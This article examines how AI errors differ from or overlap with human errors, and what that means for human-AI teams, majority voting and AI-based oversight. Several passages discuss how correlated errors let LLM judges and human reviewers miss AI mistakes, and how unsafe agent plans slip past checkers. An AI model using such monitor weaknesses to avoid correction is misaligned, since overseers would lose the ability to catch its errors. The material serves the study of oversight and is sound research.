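Models can also be unreliable in ways that a single test can miss. *Beyond accuracy*, another 2026 evaluation, ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several made no mistakes when they completed the task but failed to complete it at least once. A single successful run would have placed them among the best. Unfinished tasks are at least easier to notice than confident wrong answers. *Beyond accuracy* also cites a study in which, in 83 per cent of cases, a single run put at least one pair of models in the wrong order compared with the majority result over three runs.

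### Whether a model can signal its own doubt

A colleague who says "I'm not sure about this one" saves others a lot of checking. To be equally helpful, a model must be calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. Calibrated trust is a property of the user rather than the model, but a calibrated model makes it much easier to achieve. Even if the model made very strange mistakes, a user could still judge how likely each answer was to be wrong from its stated confidence.

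Zhou and colleagues warn that training on human feedback can ruin a model's calibration, and that developers have usually penalised hedged or uncertain answers. So the confident tone that Schneier and Sanders complain about results partly from choices developers could change. Zhou and colleagues would like models in medicine and other critical areas to learn when to decline to answer. But their figures measure how often older models avoided questions, so we can't use them to assess how well newer models judge their chances of being right.

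A user can also look for signs of uncertainty without asking the model how confident it is. If it gives different answers to the same question, she has reason to be careful. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, because the model that always picks B is consistent too. The amount of reasoning may be another sign. Hägele and colleagues found that models were less accurate on questions where they reasoned longer. But long and short attempts at the same question were about equally accurate, so a long attempt is better evidence that the question is hard than that the answer is wrong.

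Even an ideal system would admit ignorance on some questions that a person can answer. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system that never makes a false claim but may decline to answer. They prove that if people also trust the system, meaning they assume it is always accurate, there are problems that a person can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. Their proofs draw on the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. An example in Gödel's style is the sentence "This system will never assert this sentence." If the system asserted it, the sentence would be false. An accurate system must therefore never assert it, which makes the sentence true, and a person who assumes that the system is accurate can work this out. Users will rarely ask about such sentences. The result depends on strict definitions and doesn't predict how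 often a real system will fail at everyday questions.

### Learning from a machine's own record

Critics of the argument from predictability reply that we can learn how a machine fails even if it is nothing like us. In the loan example from Jacovi and colleagues, the user only needed to learn which groups of applicants the program judged well. Similarly, if a genetics clinic's records showed that its model often got Bayesian risk calculations wrong, the clinic could have a person do all of them. It would need statistical tests on enough varied cases to be sure of the pattern, but it wouldn't need a humanlike model.

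The critics can add that a machine may seem predictable when it is not. In experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants rated decision aids that made humanlike errors as more predictable, but the researchers did not test whether people predicted those aids better.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can help with mistakes that its record cannot precisely predict. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging ten answers left about a tenth of it, but the bias did not change. Averaging would therefore correct the model that picks C two times in three, but not the one that always picks B.

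Averaging repeated attempts is much harder when an AI acts as well as answers. A program can suggest a payment 32 times and let its user compare the suggestions, but it can't send the payment 32 times and take the average. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions are often irreversible, and that random errors tend to build up over many steps unless something corrects them.

A record of an AI's mistakes also goes out of date. Ray Dillinger, a reader who commented on the essay at Schneier on Security, warned that one year's models do not resemble those of two years before, and make different mistakes in different proportions. He argued that by the time people have adapted to one generation's mistakes, developers have moved on to the next. A human colleague's weaknesses rarely change overnight, but a supplier can replace a model that quickly. A nurse who has spent a year learning where her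 hospital's program goes wrong may then keep double-checking answers that are now fine while accepting new mistakes.

Humanlike mistakes would be an advantage here, because the nurse could apply what she knows about people to every new version. But this would work only if the supplier kept the mistakes humanlike through each update, and somebody would have to test every update to check.

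## Why errors unlike our own can be more useful

Even if the supplier kept the program's mistakes humanlike, the nurse might be unable to correct them. If the program misreads the same charts she does, its answer will match hers, and she will go ahead with more confidence than before. A program that failed on different charts could have stopped her. Critics of the claim about errors base their positive case on examples like this, because a partner can catch only the mistakes it does not share.

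### Human thinking and working animals

Korteling and colleagues argue that human thinking is a poor model to copy because its errors are systematic. Psychologists have described more than 200 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to see an event as inevitable once it has happened. Korteling and colleagues trace many of them to the way brain cells process signals. For example, active nerve cells dampen their neighbours, which sharpens contrasts. This helps us perceive and move but can distort how we weigh evidence. If biases come from the structure of the brain, a training course is unlikely to remove them, and anyone who gives a second opinion probably has them too.

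A machine without these biases would add something the colleague could not. Korteling and colleagues admit that people may need extra training to work with such a partner, but they think the mixture "will probably be better and safer". They would divide the work by strengths. Most people struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers but easily recognise a friend in a photograph, and for a long time the reverse was true of computers. People would still practise the machine's tasks enough to take over if it failed. Part of this division of labour is out of date, since in 2021 they expected AI to keep struggling with human language, but their argument depends only on people and machines having different strengths.

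Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab compares AI with working animals in Science Focus' *It's time to accept AI will never think like a human*. People have used pigeons to carry post, ferrets to pull electrical wire through pipes and dolphins to recover equipment from the sea. We might trust a dog to sniff out explosives, but not to make a medical diagnosis. The dog is useful at an airport because it can smell what its handler can't.

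The handler doesn't need to understand smell, because she can open the suitcase. A partner unlike us is harder to use without some such check. Darling also describes AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 that based predictions on the font a hospital used in its documents. No doctor would make that mistake, but a doctor who saw only "positive" on a screen could not have noticed the tool making it.

### Overlapping errors in 100 cases

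Suppose a person and a machine each judge the same 100 cases and get 80 right. How well they can do together depends on how much their errors overlap.

| Their errors | At least one is right | Both are right | They differ in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Independent | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| Disjoint | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Suppose a person and a machine each get 80 of 100 cases right. If their errors are identical, the machine is right on exactly the cases that the person gets right. If their errors are independent, we can't use the person's errors to predict the machine's. Both are then right on 80 per cent of 80 cases, which is 64, and both are wrong on 20 per cent of 20, which is 4. If their errors are disjoint, they are never wrong on the same case, so their errors fall on 40 different cases, 20 for each.

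At best, the pair gets every case where at least one of them is right, which requires choosing the right answer whenever only one of them has it. At worst, if they always keep an answer they agree on, they get only the cases where both are right, which happens if they choose wrongly whenever only one is right. These two numbers add up to 160 in every row because the person and the machine have 160 right answers between them. So less overlap raises the best case by exactly as much as it lowers the worst.

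Someone who settles every disagreement by tossing a coin will average 80 right answers in all three rows, so she gains nothing from the errors being different. If she chooses correctly three times in four, she gets 80 with identical errors, 88 with independent errors and 90 with disjoint ones. If she chooses correctly only one time in four, she gets 80, 72 and 70. Complementary errors can help people who can tell which answer to believe, but people often fail to do so.

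Disagreement can also show which cases need a second opinion. Suppose the cases are yes-or-no questions, so that two wrong answers always match. If the doctor and the program make identical errors, they agree on every case and are right 80 per cent of the time, as each was alone. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68 cases out of 100 and are right on 64 of those, or about 94 per cent. If their errors are disjoint, they are right whenever they agree. A hospital could accept the answers on which the two agree and pay a second doctor to review the rest, which would be 32 cases out of 100 with independent errors and 40 with disjoint errors.

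The person's task becomes harder if the machine is better than she is. Suppose the machine is right on 90 of 100 cases and its errors are independent of hers. Both are right on 72 cases, only the machine on 18, and only the person on 8. She can get 90 right by always following the machine. To beat that, she has to choose correctly in more than 18 of the 26 disagreements, or about 69 per cent, even though her own answer is right in only 8 of them.

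### When the quality of the advice is uncertain

The example assumes that we know how often the machine is right, but a scientist who asks a new model to predict the result of a new experiment usually doesn't. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when such a scientist can be sure that using the model will improve her forecasts.

Let θ be the quantity she wants to predict, such as the size of an effect, measured from its average. She has her own forecast, φH, and the AI's forecast, φAI:

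φH = λHθ + εH

φAI = λAIθ + εAI

Each λ measures how strongly the forecast responds to the truth, and each ε is an error. The truth and the errors follow bell curves, and the two errors may be correlated. Byun and Wilder scale φH so that it is the best forecast she can make alone. Her loss is the squared distance between her final forecast and the truth.

She knows how accurate her own forecasts are. She also knows how closely the AI's forecasts match hers, because she can ask it for as many as she likes. But she doesn't know how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth, because finding out would take many experiments. The model expresses this as a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and low together.

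Suppose she adds *b* times the AI's forecast to her own. Her expected loss changes by

*b*²·Var(φAI) − 2*b*·Cov(θ − φH, φAI)

where Var is the variance. The first term is the cost of letting in the AI's variation, and she always pays it. The second term is the benefit, which is positive if the AI tends to forecast high where she was too low. So the AI helps her only if it responds to what she missed. Byun and Wilder split that covariance into two parts:

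Cov(θ − φH, φAI) = Cov(θ, φAI)·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) − Cov(φH, φAI|θ)

The ratio Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) is the share of the variation in her forecasts that comes from error. The last term measures how far her errors and the AI's move together. Let δ be the lowest value that Cov(θ, φAI) could have, for all she knows, and let γ be the highest value the shared error could have. With a positive *b*, she can guarantee an improvement if and only if

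γ < δ·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH)

The largest improvement she can guarantee is

(δ·Var(φH|θ)/Var(φH) − γ)² / Var(φAI)

For example, suppose the truth and the AI's forecasts each have a variance of 1, and her forecasts have a variance of 0.5. Because of the scaling, the covariance between her forecasts and the truth is also 0.5. Her expected loss without the AI is 1 − 2(0.5) + 0.5 = 0.5, and half the variation in her forecasts is error. If δ is 0.4, the condition becomes γ < 0.2.

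| Shared error γ | Guaranteed gain | Share of her loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.2 | none | none |

Halving the margin between γ and its limit cuts the guaranteed gain to a quarter. If the AI tends to err upwards where she errs downwards, γ is negative and the gain is larger than 0.04.

When the AI shares her errors, the guarantee no longer holds, but the AI may still be useful. In the last row, the covariance between the AI's forecasts and hers is 0.4, which equals the lowest covariance the AI's forecasts might have with the truth. If their covariance with the truth were 0.6, she could reduce her loss by 0.04 by setting *b* to 0.2. If it were only 0.4, the same choice would increase her loss by 0.04. Someone who knew the true figure could benefit from any new information in the AI's forecasts, even if the errors were positively correlated,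 but someone who doesn't know it risks increasing their loss by using them.

Shared errors matter less when the forecaster is poor, because error makes up more of the variation in her forecasts and the limit on γ rises. In Byun and Wilder's simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, their cautious method beat the expert alone only when the expert's forecasts were noisier than the AI's. They see this as a step towards automation, because the AI then makes up for a weak expert rather than adding to a good one.

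### Whether AI errors differ from human errors

Byun and Wilder also compared human and LLM forecasts on two sets of real questions. The first set was 181 ForecastBench questions about future events, with GPT-5 as the AI. For the second, people and GPT-5-mini predicted the effect sizes in 43 social science survey experiments. Human and AI errors were positively correlated, at 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the survey experiments.

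The first figure probably exaggerates how alike the forecasters were. Two people who always say "50 per cent" about yes-or-no events will have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither has learned anything from the other or from the news. The human forecasts on ForecastBench also had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. In the survey experiments, which give a more believable picture, people and the AI shared some of their errors but far from all.

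Byun and Wilder then tried to make the AI's errors less like ours by changing its instructions. For example, they told it to predict and correct human mistakes, or to reason differently from a human forecaster whose reasoning it had seen. Only one of the 12 combinations of instructions and question sets made the correlation negative (−0.338). In that one, they told GPT-5-mini to forecast the survey experiments by giving an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters.

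Those instructions made the AI's own forecasts worse, raising their mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Yet combining these forecasts with the human ones gave an error of 0.00490, about 6 per cent lower than the best human-only forecast's 0.00524. Another set of instructions made the AI considerably more accurate, with an error of 0.0185, but the combined error was then 0.00519, an improvement of only 1 per cent over the best human-only forecast. These differences are small and come from 43 experiments, but they fit the theory that a less accurate adviser can be more useful if its errors offset ours.

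The positive correlations are a problem for Korteling and colleagues' argument that different hardware leads to different mistakes. LLMs run on silicon, but they learned from human writing, and a person and a model that rely on the same misleading reports may well make the same wrong forecast. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* points out that a system might reach humanlike judgements through internal representations that are nothing like ours. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also cites an early trend in image recognition, where models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

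This doesn't refute Schneier and Sanders, who complained that LLMs make mistakes no person would make. A model can share most of our errors about elections and still make such mistakes about cabbages and goats. The overlap in errors depends on the particular pair and task, and it may not carry over to the next task. Byun and Wilder fitted a formula for combining human and AI forecasts on all but one topic of the survey experiments, then tested it on the remaining topic. It did almost as well as a formula fitted to the remaining topic when that topic was issue framing, but its error was about six times as large when the topic was attitudes to immigration.

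Whether an error is caught also depends on who checks for it. Most people are bad at catching a mistake they would make themselves, but a specialist may catch it easily. A pharmacist can correct a program that prescribes like a tired doctor, but the tired doctor probably can't. Supporters of humanlike errors can therefore get some of the benefit of difference by choosing a checker who is unlikely to make the same errors.

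### AI systems that check other AI systems

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers and to label their training examples, because human experts are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues call both practices "AI oversight". Shared errors matter here just as they do between a person and a machine, because a second model that makes the same mistakes as the first will approve them.

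Software engineers had a similar idea decades ago. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 100, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in 10,000, so the vote fails about 30 times less often than a single version. If all three fail on the same inputs in the same way, the vote is no better than a single version.

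Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions from the same requirements. According to Jack Ganssle, editor of The Embedded Muse, Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each version, and many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. They rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, but limited their conclusion to the problem they had set.

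Programmers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such shared failures to ambiguous requirements that different programmers misread in the same way, and to common habits of design and reasoning. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. But the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli raised a problem that doesn't depend on this experiment. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that when lives depend on software being extremely reliable, no experiment can establish that versions fail independently, and no argument is strong enough to let engineers assume it.

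Voting among several versions of a program can help even when their failures are correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Hatton that found useful gains in such cases. The same seems to be true of AI-written programs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one experiment in which a vote among three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining different models made shared failures less common, but reliability improved by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent.

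Goel and colleagues studied how much language models' mistakes overlap. They started from a measure called error consistency:

*k* = (*c*obs − *c*exp) / (1 − *c*exp)

Here *c*obs is the share of cases on which two judges are both right or both wrong, and *c*exp is the share we would expect by chance given their accuracy. We need *c*exp because two very accurate judges will usually agree even if their errors are unrelated. For two judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, *c*exp is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. For these judges, *k* is 1 if they make identical errors, 0 if their errors are independent, and −0.25 if they are never wrong on the same case.

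Error consistency has a flaw when questions have more than two answers, because it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that each model gives to all the options, so a model that gives A a slightly higher probability than B counts as similar to one that does the reverse.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether models grade similar models too generously. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 per cent to 41. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation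 of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. A judge can therefore give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to its own, even when another company built them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a larger set of more than 350 models. On one collection of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but models from different companies could also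 match closely. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Such overlap in errors distorts grading predictably. A judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. It also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong, so it underrates stronger models. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to supervise a new, more capable model with an older one.

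Both groups also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even if different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues saw this in 130 models, and worried that people would rely more on AI for checking just as the models' mistakes became more alike. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of the trend, since two excellent models that both answer a question correctly will both be marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this possibility in small models that estimated quantities. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that are robust to extreme cases. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the official answers, too few to be the main cause of the correlation.

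Newer models still fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a group of 15 leading models, all 15 were wrong on about 3 per cent of the questions in each of two tests, so voting among them could not have corrected those errors. The 3 per cent estimate rests on only 22 questions, but it is much higher than the average correlation between pairs of models would suggest.

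A majority vote can also be wrong when a member of the group is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the vote often went to that option.

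Difference may also help when one model teaches another. Goel and colleagues had small models label examples, then trained larger models on those labels. The larger models often ended up better than their teachers, and they improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The link was weaker but still present after accounting for the gap in accuracy between them. Goel and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and that proving cause would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

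For the task in question, anyone choosing a checker should measure how much its errors overlap with those of whatever it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring again whenever a model changes, and treats a different supplier as weak evidence of independence because suppliers train their models on much of the same public text. Human reviewers need the same scrutiny, given the shared errors that Byun and Wilder found. Where possible, the work can also be checked without relying on either party. For example, a programmer can run the code, and a lawyer can look up the statute.

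## How people use advice from humanlike and unlike machines

When a person and a machine make different mistakes, the machine's advice helps only if the person can tell when to believe it and when to believe themselves. Researchers can't calculate how often people manage this, so they have to observe people taking advice. In the experiment most directly relevant to the dispute, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues gave people advice from machines that were equally accurate but failed on different questions, then recorded what people thought of the machines and how often they followed the advice.

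### Equally accurate advisers with different errors

The experiment used three tasks, each with 50 cases and two possible answers. In one, participants looked at a photograph of a face and guessed whether the person was over or under 21. In another, they read a defendant's age, gender and criminal history and predicted whether the defendant would commit a new crime within two years. In the third, they read a summary of a speed date and predicted whether one of the daters wanted to see the other again.

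The researchers first asked 305 people, about 100 for each task, to answer without advice, to find out which cases people found hard. They then built the machine advisers, or "decision aids", by changing some answers in a list of correct ones. For a humanlike aid, they changed answers to the cases people most often got wrong. For an anti-humanlike aid, they changed answers to the cases people most often got right, so it might classify an obviously elderly man as under 21, a mistake that Kahneman's test would rule out. For a third kind of aid, they chose which answers to change at random.

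Each kind of aid came in two versions. The weaker version matched the accuracy of a majority vote of the people in the first study, which was right on 76 per cent of the faces, 60 per cent of the defendants and 64 per cent of the dates. The stronger version was right 84 per cent of the time on every task. With three tasks, three kinds of error and two levels of accuracy, there were 18 aids.

Another 596 people then used one aid each, bringing the total to 901 participants. For each case, a participant answered, saw the aid's answer and then gave a final answer. The first 25 cases were practice. After each one, participants learned whether they and the aid had been right, so they could work out where the aid tended to fail. For the other 25 cases they got no feedback, but they earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

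### What people thought of the aids

On five-point scales, participants rated the humanlike aids 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable than the anti-humanlike ones. They also thought the humanlike aids were about 6 percentage points more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate.

On average, humanlike errors did not lead people to overrate an aid. The aids were right about 75 per cent of the time, and the published estimates imply that participants estimated this at about 74 per cent for humanlike aids, 72 per cent for random ones and 68 per cent for anti-humanlike ones. So the main calibration error was trusting the anti-humanlike aids too little. Humanlike aids scored significantly higher than random ones only on predictability. For usefulness and accuracy, participants mostly marked down the anti-humanlike aids, whose errors were absurd, and gave the humanlike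 ones little extra credit.

### How often people followed the advice

Participants hardly ever changed an answer that the aid agreed with, so the aids influenced answers mainly by disagreeing. The table shows how often the aids disagreed and what participants did next. The two rows that separate right advice from wrong advice come from the study's regression estimates.

| | Humanlike errors | Random errors | Anti-humanlike errors |
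|---|---|---|---|
| Aid disagreed with the participant's first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Participant then switched to the aid's answer | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Switched when the aid was right | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Switched when the aid was wrong | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Such switches as a share of all answers | 11% | 14% | 15% |

People were 17 percentage points more likely to change their answer when a humanlike aid disagreed with them than when an anti-humanlike one did. But a humanlike aid made the same mistakes as most participants, so it seldom disagreed with them. The anti-humanlike aids disagreed more than twice as often and therefore led people to change more answers overall, even though people usually kept their own answer when these aids disagreed.

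Some of the 17-point gap may come from differences in the cases where each aid contradicted people, rather than from what people thought of the aid. A humanlike aid was right on the easy cases, so a participant it contradicted on one of those had probably made a mistake and might have noticed it at once. An anti-humanlike aid was wrong on the easiest cases, so it often contradicted people who were correct and confident. The statistical analysis accounted for people switching more on some cases than on others, but on many cases the two kinds of aid still contradicted different people.

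Grgić-Hlača and colleagues saw no evidence that changing how closely an aid's errors resemble human errors helps people tell good advice from bad. But their estimates can be read differently. People accepted right advice from an anti-humanlike aid nearly three times as often as wrong advice, compared with only about 1.4 times as often for a humanlike aid. This makes sense if absurd mistakes are easy to catch. However, people also rejected nearly two thirds of the anti-humanlike aids' useful corrections.

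### What happened to accuracy

Before seeing any advice, all groups were equally accurate. Afterwards, people with anti-humanlike aids improved slightly more than people with humanlike ones, though the difference barely reached statistical significance.

The participants could have improved much more. Working alone, people were right in about 63 per cent of cases, averaged over the three tasks. Someone who always chose correctly between her own answer and the aid's would have been right in about 82 per cent of cases with a humanlike aid and about 98 per cent with an anti-humanlike one. These are rough ceilings, estimated from people's accuracy alone, the aids' accuracy and how often the two disagreed. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people with humanlike aids came significantly closer to their ceiling.

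Supporters of humanlike errors can use these results to argue that people listen more to an adviser whose mistakes make sense to them, but critics can answer that people still got more right answers from the adviser with strange mistakes. Patients and defendants care about accuracy, so the results support the critics slightly more. However, the researchers planned only their tests of perceptions and advice-taking in advance. The analysis of accuracy was exploratory and needs repeating before anyone relies on such a small difference.

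The aids were also synthetic and extreme. No real program makes all its mistakes on exactly the cases people find easiest, and a real program's errors would probably fall between the two designs. The participants were American internet users with no special training, who might treat advice differently than a judge or radiologist would.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that a developer with several equally accurate models could choose between them by how humanlike their errors are. The choice would depend on whether it matters more that people heed each objection or that the aid changes more answers overall. The researchers also warn that someone could use such findings to make people rely too much on a poor aid. If a seller's product made only plausible mistakes, customers might follow its advice more readily, including when it was wrong.

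### Older evidence on people and algorithms

Psychologists had already found that people judge a machine's mistakes harshly, a tendency that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named "algorithm aversion" in 2015. According to Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people in that study who saw a human and an algorithm make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm faster, and then preferred the human's advice. That study varied who made the mistake, whereas Grgić-Hlača and colleagues varied the mistakes and always told people that a machine had made them. A machine that makes strange errors may therefore lose trust both because it is a machine and because no person would make those errors.

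Most studies up to 2022 found that people preferred human advice to an algorithm's, a tendency called "algorithm aversion". Some found the opposite, which researchers called "algorithm appreciation", and the results varied with the task. These studies predate the spread of chatbots, so they are a poor guide to how strongly people prefer human advice now.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone teaches, combinations were most likely to succeed in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI alone, and in content creation tasks.

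This average doesn't show why the combinations failed. The two partners may have made the same mistakes, so neither could correct the other, or different mistakes, and people failed to recognize which partner was right. Human teams often fail to use their differences too. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, cite classic studies in which groups focused on information that everyone already had and neglected what only one member knew. They still want developers to build AI that complements people instead of emulating them, and argue that this will take deliberate coordination.

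### When a clinician and an AI beat both

To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs to know what the person would have said without the AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, therefore studied cases in which a clinician gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. They recorded each case as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Four patterns matter when the clinician and the AI disagree:

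| Pattern | First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What the clinician did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | right | wrong | right | rightly overruled the AI |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | wrongly overruled the AI |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | rightly followed the AI |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | wrongly followed the AI |

Suppose clinicians never change an answer that the AI agrees with. Their final answers then differ from the AI's only where they overrule it, and from their own first answers only where they follow it. So

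Pr(final right) − Pr(AI right) = Pr(101) − Pr(010)

Pr(final right) − Pr(clinician right) = Pr(011) − Pr(100)

Synergy means that the final answers are more accurate than those of either the clinician or the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call improvement over the AI "human correction" and improvement over the clinician "algorithmic correction". If the AI is more accurate than the clinician, human correction is enough for synergy, because final answers that improve on the AI's also improve on the clinician's.

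In practice, clinicians sometimes abandon an answer that the AI has confirmed. The pattern is 110 when they abandon a right answer for a wrong one, and 001 when they correct a mistake they shared with the AI. Synergy then requires each of the two differences to exceed Pr(110) − Pr(001).

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to data from seven clinical tasks. The last column of the table below shows error consistency, *k*, calculated from their counts. This measure, which Goel and colleagues built on, is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical.

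| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final answers | Overruled the AI rightly / wrongly | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 0.04 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 0.34 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 0.01 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 0.15 |
| Bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 0.37 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 0.13 |
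| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 0.36 |

The final answers were more accurate than either the clinicians alone or the AI alone in three tasks: spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In all three, the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. In the other four tasks, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians were wrong more often than right when they overruled it.

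On the knee scans, the clinicians made 1,548 decisions. By overruling the AI, they corrected 202 of its mistakes but replaced 238 of its right answers with wrong ones, a net loss of 36. They also changed 11 answers from right to wrong when the AI had agreed with them, and corrected only one mistake that both had made, a net loss of another 10. In total, they had 46 fewer right answers than the AI alone.

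A team can do better than both of its members only if their errors differ, but in these seven tasks the amount of difference doesn't predict whether the team will succeed. On the knee scans, the clinicians' errors and the AI's were almost independent, so there was plenty for each to correct, yet the clinicians did worse than if they had always followed the AI. On the colorectal lesions, the errors overlapped much more, but the clinicians were good at spotting when the AI was wrong, and the team succeeded.

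Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures relied too little on the AI. Across those tasks, they wrongly overruled it 1,339 times and wrongly followed it 169 times. They were far too attached to their own first answers, and more deference would have helped them. Over-reliance therefore doesn't explain these failures, though Campagner and colleagues attribute them to a "dominance trap", in which users come to rely too heavily on an AI that is much better than they are and stop correcting it. The trap can still arise without over-reliance, because the better the AI is, the more selective a person has to be in overruling it.

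Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing users down, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. But clinicians in all seven studies already did that, and it may even have contributed to the problem if they were reluctant to abandon an answer they had just given. Two of the paper's other suggestions fit the counts better: training people on examples of the AI's errors, and showing them how reliable the AI is on the particular case.

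They also conclude that when a computer rather than a person combines the two judgements, developers should give the AI a distinct perspective rather than have it simulate human reasoning. The data don't provide a direct test of this, because researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven tasks, including all four failures. Its errors in those tasks reflect the researchers' choices, so they are weak evidence of where a working diagnostic program would go wrong.

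### People who check an AI's work

Developers also ask people to judge AI output, for example whether a chatbot has lied or an agent's plan is dangerous. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 such questions from eight datasets. They had 416 raters answer them, usually three per question, and took the most common answer as the human verdict. The AI models Claude Sonnet and Gemini answered the same questions.

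Without help, the human committees were right on 62.5 per cent of questions and Sonnet on 65.3 per cent. Only the committees were right on 12.7 per cent of questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 per cent. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right on 78.0 per cent.

People's errors also correlated less with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with Gemini's (0.60). This supports the critics' view that a human checker can add something that a second AI cannot. How much a human checker could add here depends partly on how Shi and colleagues chose the questions, since they left out datasets on which their screening model scored 70 per cent or more.

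The researchers then tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, falling to 61.7 per cent with the first method and rising to 64.5 per cent with the second.

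Those changes were small, but the raters' errors had become more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the committees' accuracy was 36.7 per cent without help and 20.6 per cent with its suggestions. For Gemini, the figures were 36.2 and 21.8 per cent. On questions the models got right, help raised the committees' accuracy by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Help therefore improved accuracy mainly where the AI didn't need checking. When raters judged detailed plans that were unsafe, they recognised 89.7 per cent of them as unsafe without help, 81.2 per cent with the first method and 84.9 per cent with the second.

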